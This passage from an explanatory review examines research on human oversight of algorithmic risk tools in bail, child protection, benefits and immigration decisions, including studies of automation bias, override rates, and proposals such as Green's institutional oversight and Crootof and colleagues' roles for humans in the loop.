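The evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to the people involved. Since 2016 the county has used a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Green's survey of oversight policies included the rules for this tool and one other controversial American tool. The tool searches public records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A call screener considers the score together with what the caller said. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a supervisor must approve a decision not to open one.

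For a time, a technical fault made the system compute some of its inputs wrongly, so screeners unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared those scores with what the correct ones would have been. Screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

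This is close to what lawmakers hope for from a human reviewer. The screeners had separate sources of information, which the bail judges mostly lacked. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, so a score that clashed with both would have looked odd. But checking the records would not reveal an error that the score shares with them. If the county's files overstate the risk in poor families because those families have more contact with public agencies, a screener who checks the score against the files will find that they agree.

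*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, combined four years of screening decisions with interviews. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 9% with the screeners' decisions, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account, such as whether the allegation was serious.

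The comparison is hypothetical, because the county did not let the tool decide alone. A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean better decisions, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that human discretion always adds bias to a neutral score. In bail, Angelova and colleagues found that about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm.

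### Poland and the Home Office: when agreeing is less work

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using a computer-scored interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and those in the third group, rated furthest from work, could get very little. Advisers were allowed to change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

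This looks like token review, and the number is not the only evidence for that. Advisers had little time for each person, and some feared trouble with their superiors. The EDPS noted that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. But advisers who disagreed with a profile could also change it without an override that would appear in the statistics. They typed in the answers that the profile depended on, so asking a question again, or recording a vague answer differently, could produce another profile.

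The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what action officials should take on the cases of people whom the government may remove from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to the training manuals, officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button, without giving a reason, but had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons if they rejected one. The Home Office replied that officials review every recommendation.

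When officials explain why they rejected a recommendation, developers can learn where the tool goes wrong. Having to explain also discourages arbitrary departures like those the bail judges made. The drawback is that it gives officials an incentive to agree with the tool. The manuals do not show the effect of this incentive, which would depend on how often officials reject recommendations and how often they should.

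Requiring officials to give reasons also does not always make them defer. Kentucky's judges had to justify only their departures, and they departed in about half of the relevant cases, but two spoken words were enough to meet the requirement. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's agreement and still resisted wrong scores. Polish advisers had managers who did not want changes. The attitude within the office seems to matter at least as much as the formal requirement, though these cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of either. Later experiments tested the effect of reason-giving directly.

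### What an override rate can show

An agency that wants to prove its staff are exercising judgment will be tempted to count overrides. Critics who suspect rubber-stamping count them too. The trouble is that the rate combines three separate quantities:

override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

Here w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those wrong ones that the reviewer overturns, and f is the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns by mistake. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 recommendations:

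| | Accurate tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, random overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 5,300 |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 180 | 106 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 20 | 94 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 40 | 5,288 |

In the careful office, an attentive person should produce a rate of about 2%, because there is little to correct. In the other office, the same rate leaves more than 5,000 mistakes uncorrected. Poland's low rate therefore does not on its own prove that advisers were rubber-stamping, and it certainly does not prove that the profiles were accurate. The reports of pressure from managers are better evidence of rubber-stamping, and establishing accuracy would require checking the profiles themselves.

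High override rates are also hard to interpret. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A federal judge cited these departures in a case in which the county's cash-bail system was held unconstitutional, partly because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' override rates had no detectable relationship to their skill. Angelova and colleagues also cite a hiring study in which managers who overruled a test more often ended up with worse employees. In a medical study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed drug guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

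Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably worried about bad publicity, which fits Albright's account of blame, but an auditor who saw only the falling override rate might have concluded that they had come to trust the tool or had stopped thinking. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) discusses the related concern that a score which misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage the standing of the judge who uses it.

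How often officials reject recommendations also doesn't measure how much the recommendations influence them. The mid-Atlantic judges rejected more than half of all recommendations to detain, but their release rate still dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. An official who agrees with every recommendation may have reached the same view independently each time. Unless officials have to record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, nobody can tell from the log whether that official considered each case independently or never opened the file.

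The more informative studies tested whether officials overrode the algorithm in the right cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues could test this because a fault had produced scores that they knew were wrong. Angelova and colleagues could do so because similar defendants had been assigned to different judges by chance. An ordinary agency has neither advantage unless it creates one, for instance by having a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

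## 2019 onwards: experiments on whether people catch an algorithm's errors

Experiments can use cases with known outcomes and randomly assign who sees the recommendation, which an ordinary agency can't do. Researchers typically take closed cases, show an algorithm's prediction to some participants but not others, and compare everyone's answers with what happened. Most participants in the early experiments were members of the public working online for a few dollars. Later experiments used civil servants, police officers, recruiters and bank staff. One took place in a Wisconsin court and another in a child-protection agency.

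### People with a score, and the score without people

Ben Green, who surveyed the oversight policies, ran an early experiment with Yiling Chen, a computer scientist at Harvard (Green and Chen, 2019, *Disparate Interactions*). They recruited 554 people in June 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

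One group saw only the profile, which gave the defendant's age, race, sex, type of offence and record. The other group also saw an estimate from a tool that the researchers had built from the same kind of data, leaving out race and sex. When one defendant later got into trouble and another did not, the tool gave the first a higher score about 67% of the time, which is about as accurate as the tools used in American courts.

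Participants earned a bonus according to a formula that rewards honest estimates:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

| | People alone | People with the tool | Tool alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate, with a cut-off at 50% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

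The tool made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it. Of those who had the tool, 24% beat it on their 25 cases and 64% did worse. In the exit survey, 156 participants described how they had used the tool's score. The ten who said they followed it completely had the best average result and the nine who said they ignored it had the worst, though both groups were tiny.

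*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) found the same pattern in a larger experiment in March 2019. In it, 1,156 people did the bail task and 732 did a similar one about whether borrowers would repay a loan. On bail, unaided participants averaged 0.750, those shown a plain score averaged 0.774, and the tool itself averaged 0.803. On loans, the figures were 0.757, 0.802 and 0.823.

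For comparison, a person who answered 30% every time without reading anything would have scored about 0.781 on the 300 defendants in the sample, 32.3% of whom got into trouble. The same answer would have scored 0.806 on the loans, where 26% of borrowers defaulted. Both scores are slightly better than those of people who had read the profiles and seen the tool's plain estimate. The tool helped partly because its training on thousands of records captured how common failure is, which a newcomer to bail decisions would not know.

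### Telling a good score from a bad one

A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool on average could still be useful by relying on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Green and Chen looked for this ability and found almost no sign of it.

In *Disparate Interactions*, each participant saw a different random set of defendants, and the tool's average score varied widely between sets, from 0.69 to 0.91. Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their set. Those who were more confident in their own predictions did slightly worse. Participants did know roughly how much the tool had influenced them.

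In the larger experiment, Green and Chen presented the score in five ways. People could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the tool's in any of them. The researchers also checked whether people gave the score more weight when it was closer to the truth. People did so in one of the ten combinations of task and presentation. In three others they gave it more weight when it was further off, and in the remaining six there was no relationship.

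This is a severe test because a single file rarely contains anything that would expose a bad probability, and the participants had almost no information that the tool lacked. Even the outcome may not reveal an error. If the tool gives a defendant a 30% risk of missing court and he misses it, the estimate was not necessarily wrong, since three in ten such defendants would be expected to do so. The Allegheny County screeners in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* had other information to check a score against, and the wrong scores they resisted came from a technical fault. A corrupted score may conflict with the file in a way that a correctly calculated but imprecise one does not.

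The bail task is still close to what some courts ask of judges. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court told courts to use discretion when assessing a COMPAS score. Green and Chen argue that this instruction assumes judges can evaluate predictions, which their participants could not reliably do.

### Whose risk went up

Every participant in the experiments drew from the same pool of defendants, so the researchers could measure how far the score had moved people's estimates. For each defendant they calculated

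influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate of people without the tool, t the average estimate of people with it, and r the tool's own estimate. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the tool and 1 means that they adopted its number. The average in *Disparate Interactions* was 0.61.

The tool's influence was the same for Black and white defendants when its estimate was lower than the unaided one, but when its estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. If unaided participants put a defendant's risk at 30% and the tool put it at 40%, the estimate would rise to 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one. The difference is small for one person, but it always makes the estimate higher for Black defendants.

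Participants were also more likely to raise the tool's estimate for Black defendants than for white ones (30% against 22%) and less likely to lower it (29% against 37%). Race had no significant effect on these changes once the researchers controlled for other facts about the defendant. Participants raised the estimate for defendants with more arrests and convictions or an earlier failure to appear, which Black defendants in the data had more often. But the tool's estimate already accounted for those facts, so participants were counting them twice.

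The gap was wider in the second experiment. Among people who saw a plain score higher than the unaided estimate, Green and Chen measured an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. The influence was greater for Black defendants under all five presentations, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

An agency that tested only its software would miss the extra disparity, because the tool's estimates were the same whoever read them and the disparity came from how people used them.

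### A better prediction and a different policy

Both experiments asked for predictions, but officials making decisions must also weigh the predicted risk against other considerations. A judge weighs the risk of releasing a defendant against that person's liberty, and a government lender weighs the risk of default against the purpose of the loan programme. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the prediction and leaves the weighing to the official. Green and Chen (2020) tested that assumption with 2,140 online participants in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

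A score can change a decision by changing how risky someone looks or by changing how much risk matters. Asking the same participants for both a prediction and a decision would have drawn their attention to risk whether or not they saw a score, so the researchers gave the two tasks to separate groups. A quarter of the participants each predicted the risk of 40 defendants or loan applicants. Each of the rest made 30 decisions, either to detain or release defendants or to reject or approve loan applicants. In each group, some people saw a score and others did not. The researchers then used the average prediction about a defendant as an estimate of the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

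In the bail task, the fitted relationship between perceived risk and detention was:

- without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × risk
- with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × risk

Risk is measured in units of ten percentage points. The second line is steeper and crosses the first at a risk of about 42%. The score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%.

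The score made participants' loan decisions stricter at nearly every level of perceived risk. When participants thought an applicant had a 30% chance of defaulting, they rejected the applicant 8.7% of the time without the score and 18.8% of the time with it. The score also lowered their average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet the overall rejection rate hardly changed. The researchers' simulation suggests that the better predictions alone would have reduced rejections from about 22% to 15%, and that the stricter attitude to risk raised them back to 23%.

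Whether the change in the bail task was harmful is debatable. It reduced detention overall and raised the share of "accurate" decisions in the simulation from 57.7% to 60.4%, where accuracy means detaining only people who would have got into trouble. But it also widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. Green and Chen mainly object that nobody had chosen the new balance. A legislature that adopts a tool to improve predictions may also get a policy change it never voted for, and the people applying it may not notice. Participants who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

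The loan result depends heavily on treating one group's predictions as a measure of another group's perceptions. The people making predictions had to give a percentage, were shown one by the tool, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had good reason to copy it. The people making decisions had less reason to do so. If they simply paid less attention to the tool, they would have kept seeing applicants as risky, and this would have appeared in the analysis as greater aversion to risk. The bail result is less exposed to this problem because the tool changed the average estimate by under two points.

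### Civil servants, police officers and advice they already believed

None of the participants in the preceding experiments worked for a government. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) tested automation bias and selective adherence separately in the Netherlands, first on members of the public and then on civil servants.

Three experiments tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction against the evidence when it came from an algorithm. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904,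 and the third had 1,345, all of them civil servants.

That null result concerns only the difference between how people treat a machine's advice and how they treat a person's. It could occur because people judged both correctly or because they gave both too much weight. If a caseworker refuses a claimant because of a wrong flag, it matters little to the claimant that the caseworker would also have believed a colleague.

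To test selective adherence, the researchers varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it did not matter whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern.

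Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that timing explains the difference. They surveyed the civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families. Officials who had just read about discrimination by algorithm would have been wary of it. They may also have wanted their survey answers to look good, or officials may be less prone to this bias than the public. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every civil servant took part after the scandal.

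*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system that recommended where to look. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own intuition about the case, and explanations of the system's reasoning did not increase their trust. They were not deferring blindly, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation that contradicted a mistaken intuition, which is when a recommendation is most useful.

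### Fair and unfair recommendations in hiring and lending

Human review is often supposed to protect people from discrimination by software. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether it does. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, while others used one programmed to be fair.

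The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their review did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

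The equal rates are not very surprising, because a reviewer sees one application at a time, and the rejection of one qualified woman looks much like any other. The discrimination appears only when someone compares how the system treated many similar men and women, and a recruiter working through a queue has no occasion to do that. Choosing the fairer system before anyone used it had more effect than relying on the recruiter to notice the difference.

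### Dane County: a judge with and without the score

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, involved real defendants and a judge who could jail them. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the first real-world randomized trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

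A court clerk numbered cases in sequence as they arrived. The judge received a printout only if the last digit of the case number was even. It showed the three scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get or avoid a printout. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's home, job and family, or about the crime.

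Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers planned to follow each case for two years. They recorded whether the judge released the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or required cash. They also recorded whether the defendant missed court, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime. The preliminary analysis covers 1,891 people from the first twelve months, each followed for a year.

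| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Overall, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what happened afterwards. Women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the score and 84% with it, while the rate for men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

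Similar totals do not prove that the decisions were equally good, because the score might have led the judge to hold different people. A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone on a signature who then misses court, which the records show. A judge can also make a mistake by requiring cash bail from someone who would have come back without it, but no record can show this because nobody knows what that person would have done on a signature bond.

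Random assignment gets around part of this problem. The share of people who would have returned on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them either received a signature bond or had to find cash unnecessarily, so

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature releases who returned)

Without the score, 51.6% of all defendants received a signature bond and came to court. With it, 51.1% did. Unnecessary cash bail therefore rose by about 0.6 percentage points, while releases followed by a missed court date rose by 0.2. If both mistakes count equally, the score added roughly 0.8 mistakes per hundred cases. The same sum for new crimes gives a reduction of 1.7. Each estimate has a standard error of nearly four points, so neither differs detectably from zero. (The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision.)

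Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool's recommendations, and the tool alone. They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions less accurate. Comparisons with the tool alone are less exact. When the judge required cash but the tool would have released the person without it, the outcome of that release is unknown, so the data only limit the answer to a range.

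One of the tool's main faults was that it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it, and did so more often for non-white defendants. The preliminary analysis had already found the recommendations too harsh unless one considers a new crime much worse than unnecessary bail. A county that held that view could rank the tool and the judge differently.

This is almost the reverse of the result in the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues found most judges less accurate than the algorithm. They compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so the severity of the tool's recommendations did not count against it, whereas in Dane County it did. The Dane County judge also had the officer's account and sometimes heard from both lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges had little beyond a written report.

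Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available at the end of 2026, and it concerns a model deciding by itself. The trial used numerical scores, so it did not test whether a judge could spot the mistakes in a model's fluent written recommendation.

### A child-protection trial with better results

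*Better Together?* (2025) reports another randomized trial, which gave child-protection workers a tool that predicted whether the authorities would move a child into foster care within two years. The trial measured what happened to the children rather than whether workers agreed with the tool's score.

The researchers encouraged workers to open the tool for every referral, so that they would treat both groups of cases alike apart from the score. The tool displayed a score for some children and none for the others, and workers wrote down either the score or "No Score". Checking was optional, so the trial measures the effect of making a score available, not of requiring workers to use it.

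Children came to less harm when workers had access to the tool, and racial disparities in harm narrowed among children with low scores. The tool was trained to predict removals rather than harm, so the workers must have been doing more than acting on its scores. After the trial, the agency made scores available for every child, which weakened the comparison between the two groups and makes the longer-term effect harder to measure.

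The results of the two field trials are compatible, because a score can have little effect on one judge's bail decisions and still help a team of caseworkers who meet to discuss a family.

### When a combination beats the better half

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks for a general pattern in 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

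On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. They also did better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people.

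An invented example suggests why the starting point matters. An AI system gets 80 of 100 cases right and an official gets 70. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 30, where the AI is right in 20 and the official in 10. To match the AI, the official must settle two-thirds of those disagreements correctly. Settling them by coin toss would give 75 correct decisions on average, more than the official alone but fewer than the AI.

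If the official is the one who gets 80 right, the break-even point is still two in three but is much easier to reach. Officials who keep their own view unless the AI gives them a strong reason to change it start with 80 right, and lose some of those only when they wrongly switch to the AI's view. When the AI is better, officials have to give up their own view in most disagreements, including many in which they feel sure. Green and Chen's participants were badly placed to do that because their confidence was no guide to their accuracy.

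The pattern holds on average but not everywhere. In Dane County the judge was more accurate than the tool, yet the combination brought no detectable gain. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected also predate the current language models, which outperform people at many more tasks than the systems of 2023 did. If the pattern persists, a person who reviews a strong model's decisions will more often be the weaker partner. Experiments with older systems cannot show whether it will persist, partly because a model that can explain and discuss a case gives a reviewer more information than a score does and can also persuade the reviewer in more ways.

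### What online participants cannot show about officials

Green and Chen say that their results do not describe experts making real decisions. Their participants spent about 19 minutes on the whole session, had no training in bail law, and knew that their choices would not put anyone in jail. They also could not telephone a relative or question a lawyer, which an official can do if given the time.

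Officials also answer to other people. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that accountability to others reduces automation bias, while time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on software. A caseworker may face all three at once, so an experiment that leaves them out could overestimate or underestimate a bias.

The cases have limits too. The bail experiments could include only defendants whom a judge had released, since nobody knows how the detained ones would have behaved. Participants therefore never saw the defendants who had worried judges most, and a judge's extra information might matter most in those cases. The weakness of invented cases is that the researcher decides how often the advice is wrong and how obvious the errors are. An error is easier to catch in a teacher's file that contains a clear contradiction than in a benefit claim in which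 nothing looks odd.

There is still a case for experiments on laypeople. Green and Chen point out that judges show many of the same biases as other people, and that finance professionals are if anything more prone to some of them. They also cite a simulated sentencing experiment with 340 judges, in which seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. Professional training therefore did not stop a defendant's background from affecting how these judges responded to a score. An agency can also run a lay experiment before it adopts a tool, whereas evidence from practice comes only after the tool has affected people for years. Green and Chen propose using lay experiments as a first screen, followed by tests on experts.

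The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't show how people use a tool after months of working with it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. An experiment that calculates one average influence for all scores would not reveal this habit. The habit would matter a good deal to a family whose middling score was badly wrong, because the caseworkers might never have discussed the score.

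## 2019 onwards: the argument against relying on a human reviewer, and the replies

Two articles published in 2019 questioned the role of the person in the loop. *Strange Loops*, by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, described people who appear to decide but have no power over the result, such as a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only repeat what the computer allows. In the other article, M. C. Elish described the "moral crumple zone", her term for an operator who takes the blame when a system that other people designed goes wrong, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Green drew on both problems in a 2022 journal article about law, arguing that lawmakers should stop relying on human oversight to make government algorithms safe.

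### What 41 policies asked people to do

Green's survey covered 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American risk tools used in criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by what they required of the human reviewer.

- Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software. Twelve of these explicitly let the person affected ask for human review afterwards.
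- Fourteen stressed the official's discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, required a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and the developer of COMPAS wanted agencies to encourage staff to override its scores where appropriate.
- Seven required "meaningful" involvement. None defined the word precisely, but between them they suggested that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

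Green argues that none of these requirements reliably protects people. Restricting solely automated decisions changes little in courts or child protection, where an official already makes the final decision. When people have a right to human review after a decision, the harm can continue while they wait.

His case against discretion rests on experiments, including his own with Chen, in which people misjudged when to override a prediction. He also cites London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system and judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

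Green thinks "meaningful" review would fail for similar reasons. Judges can already disagree with a score, and often do so badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output have led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Telling people to consider everything is not enough either, because automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" suggests. He mentions only in a clause that screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores. Many of the experiments he cites also gave people little information that the algorithm lacked. These experiments justify refusing to assume that oversight works, though they don't show that it can't. That is enough to support Green's proposal that agencies prove their reviewers are effective before relying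 on them.

### False comfort and misplaced blame

The second half of his argument is that requiring human review makes a tool look safe even when the reviewer is ineffective, so the agency faces less political pressure to show that the tool works well.

Green says a lawmaker might want officials to override an algorithm because it is inaccurate or unfair, or because it leaves out something that matters to the decision. In either case, he argues, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it, because officials cannot be relied on to make up for its flaws. He finds the same problem in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a risk score partly because the score had made no difference to the sentence. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is never allowed to change one is useless.

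An agency can also change its description of a tool to suit the audience. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

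Ministers still use the person in the loop as a defence. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, when critics called the Australian disability insurance agency's automated assessments "Roboplanning", the minister, Bill Shorten, replied that a human stayed in the loop and could modify people's plans. That may well be an important difference from a fully automated scheme, depending on how often staff modify plans and whether they modify the right ones. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare such reassurances to a polluting company's green advertising. They advise anyone who hears the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it.

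Green's examples show that agencies use human review to deflect criticism, but not that they would have dropped their tools without that defence. He does not compare places that had a human-in-the-loop mandate with similar places that lacked one, which he would need to do to establish this.

### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative for high-stakes uses is institutional oversight, a two-stage process that moves the main check from individual cases to the decision to adopt the tool.

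In the first stage, the agency writes a public justification for using the tool. The agency must show that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning that it would not be unacceptable however accurate the tool was. Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates for red lines. The agency then considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on testing, transparency and the stakes. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide with little or no human involvement, and too much involvement may make the decisions worse. In the mixed cases, people decide alone by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit.

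If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also test the combination before using it, first with laypeople and then with its own staff. The invented benefits agency would have to show that its caseworkers behave more like Reviewer C, who reads the files, than like Reviewer A, who accepts every flag. Reporting that its tool wrongly flags 10% of proper claims would not be enough. The agency would also need a plan to monitor caseworkers afterwards, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

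In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and must approve it before the agency may use the tool. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a city department that wants surveillance technology to publish a report, discuss it at an open council meeting and obtain the council's consent. For US federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to public comments.

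Laws of the time already required some agencies to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance. According to Green, none required them to test how people would use it. Some later statutes adopted parts of this approach.

### The person's job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also think lawmakers carelessly add people to algorithmic systems, but take no position on whether a person or an algorithm should decide. They want lawmakers to specify the person's job and then regulate the whole system so that the person can do it.

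"Humans in the Loop" calls the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Machines are good at repetitive work and people at unusual situations, so a lawmaker assigns routine cases to the machine and unusual ones to the person. This ignores the time a person needs to take over. US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's driving software gave up control less than a second before impact. A human driver may handle strange debris on a road better than software, but nobody can do so in less than a second.

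Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person may have. The last column of this table applies them to the invented benefits agency.

| Role | Purpose | What it would take in the benefits agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias or unusual circumstances | The full file, time to read it and power to overturn a flag |
| Resilience | Keep things going, or stop them, when the system fails | Staff who can still assess claims without the tool |
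| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of why the tool flagged the claim |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | A chance for the claimant to speak to someone |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Real authority over the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done | A name on the form |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A limit on how many claims one official can refuse |
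| Warm body | Preserve a job | A post |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Staff who can enter facts and explain results |

A caseworker can fill several of these roles at once, and the roles can conflict. For example, a claimant may feel respected after talking to an official who makes more mistakes than the tool. A professional body that wants to protect jobs may argue that reviewers are needed to correct errors, because that reason sounds better. Crootof and colleagues want such aims stated openly, since an agency cannot tell whether its reviewers are succeeding if nobody has said what they are for.

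Their evidence on correction includes a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, because they may have received different kinds of cases. Even if they do, nearly half of the accusations they reviewed were wrong. The figures support both having a reviewer and Green's view that a reviewer does not make a bad tool fit for use.

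Crootof and colleagues present US rules for automatic train control as a model of better regulation. Designers must build systems that limit how much information an operator has to process, warn the operator in time to act, and explain what the automation did and why. Railway companies must write down their assumptions about human performance so that someone can check them later. By contrast, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required the provider to design a system for oversight and the user to follow the instructions. Crootof and colleagues think this left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together.

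This kind of regulation is expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that it may not always be worth the cost. It also works best when success is easy to recognise, as when a railway regulator counts collisions. There is no comparable number when a regulator puts a person into a system to protect dignity or prevent discrimination, and Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably verify that the person is succeeding.

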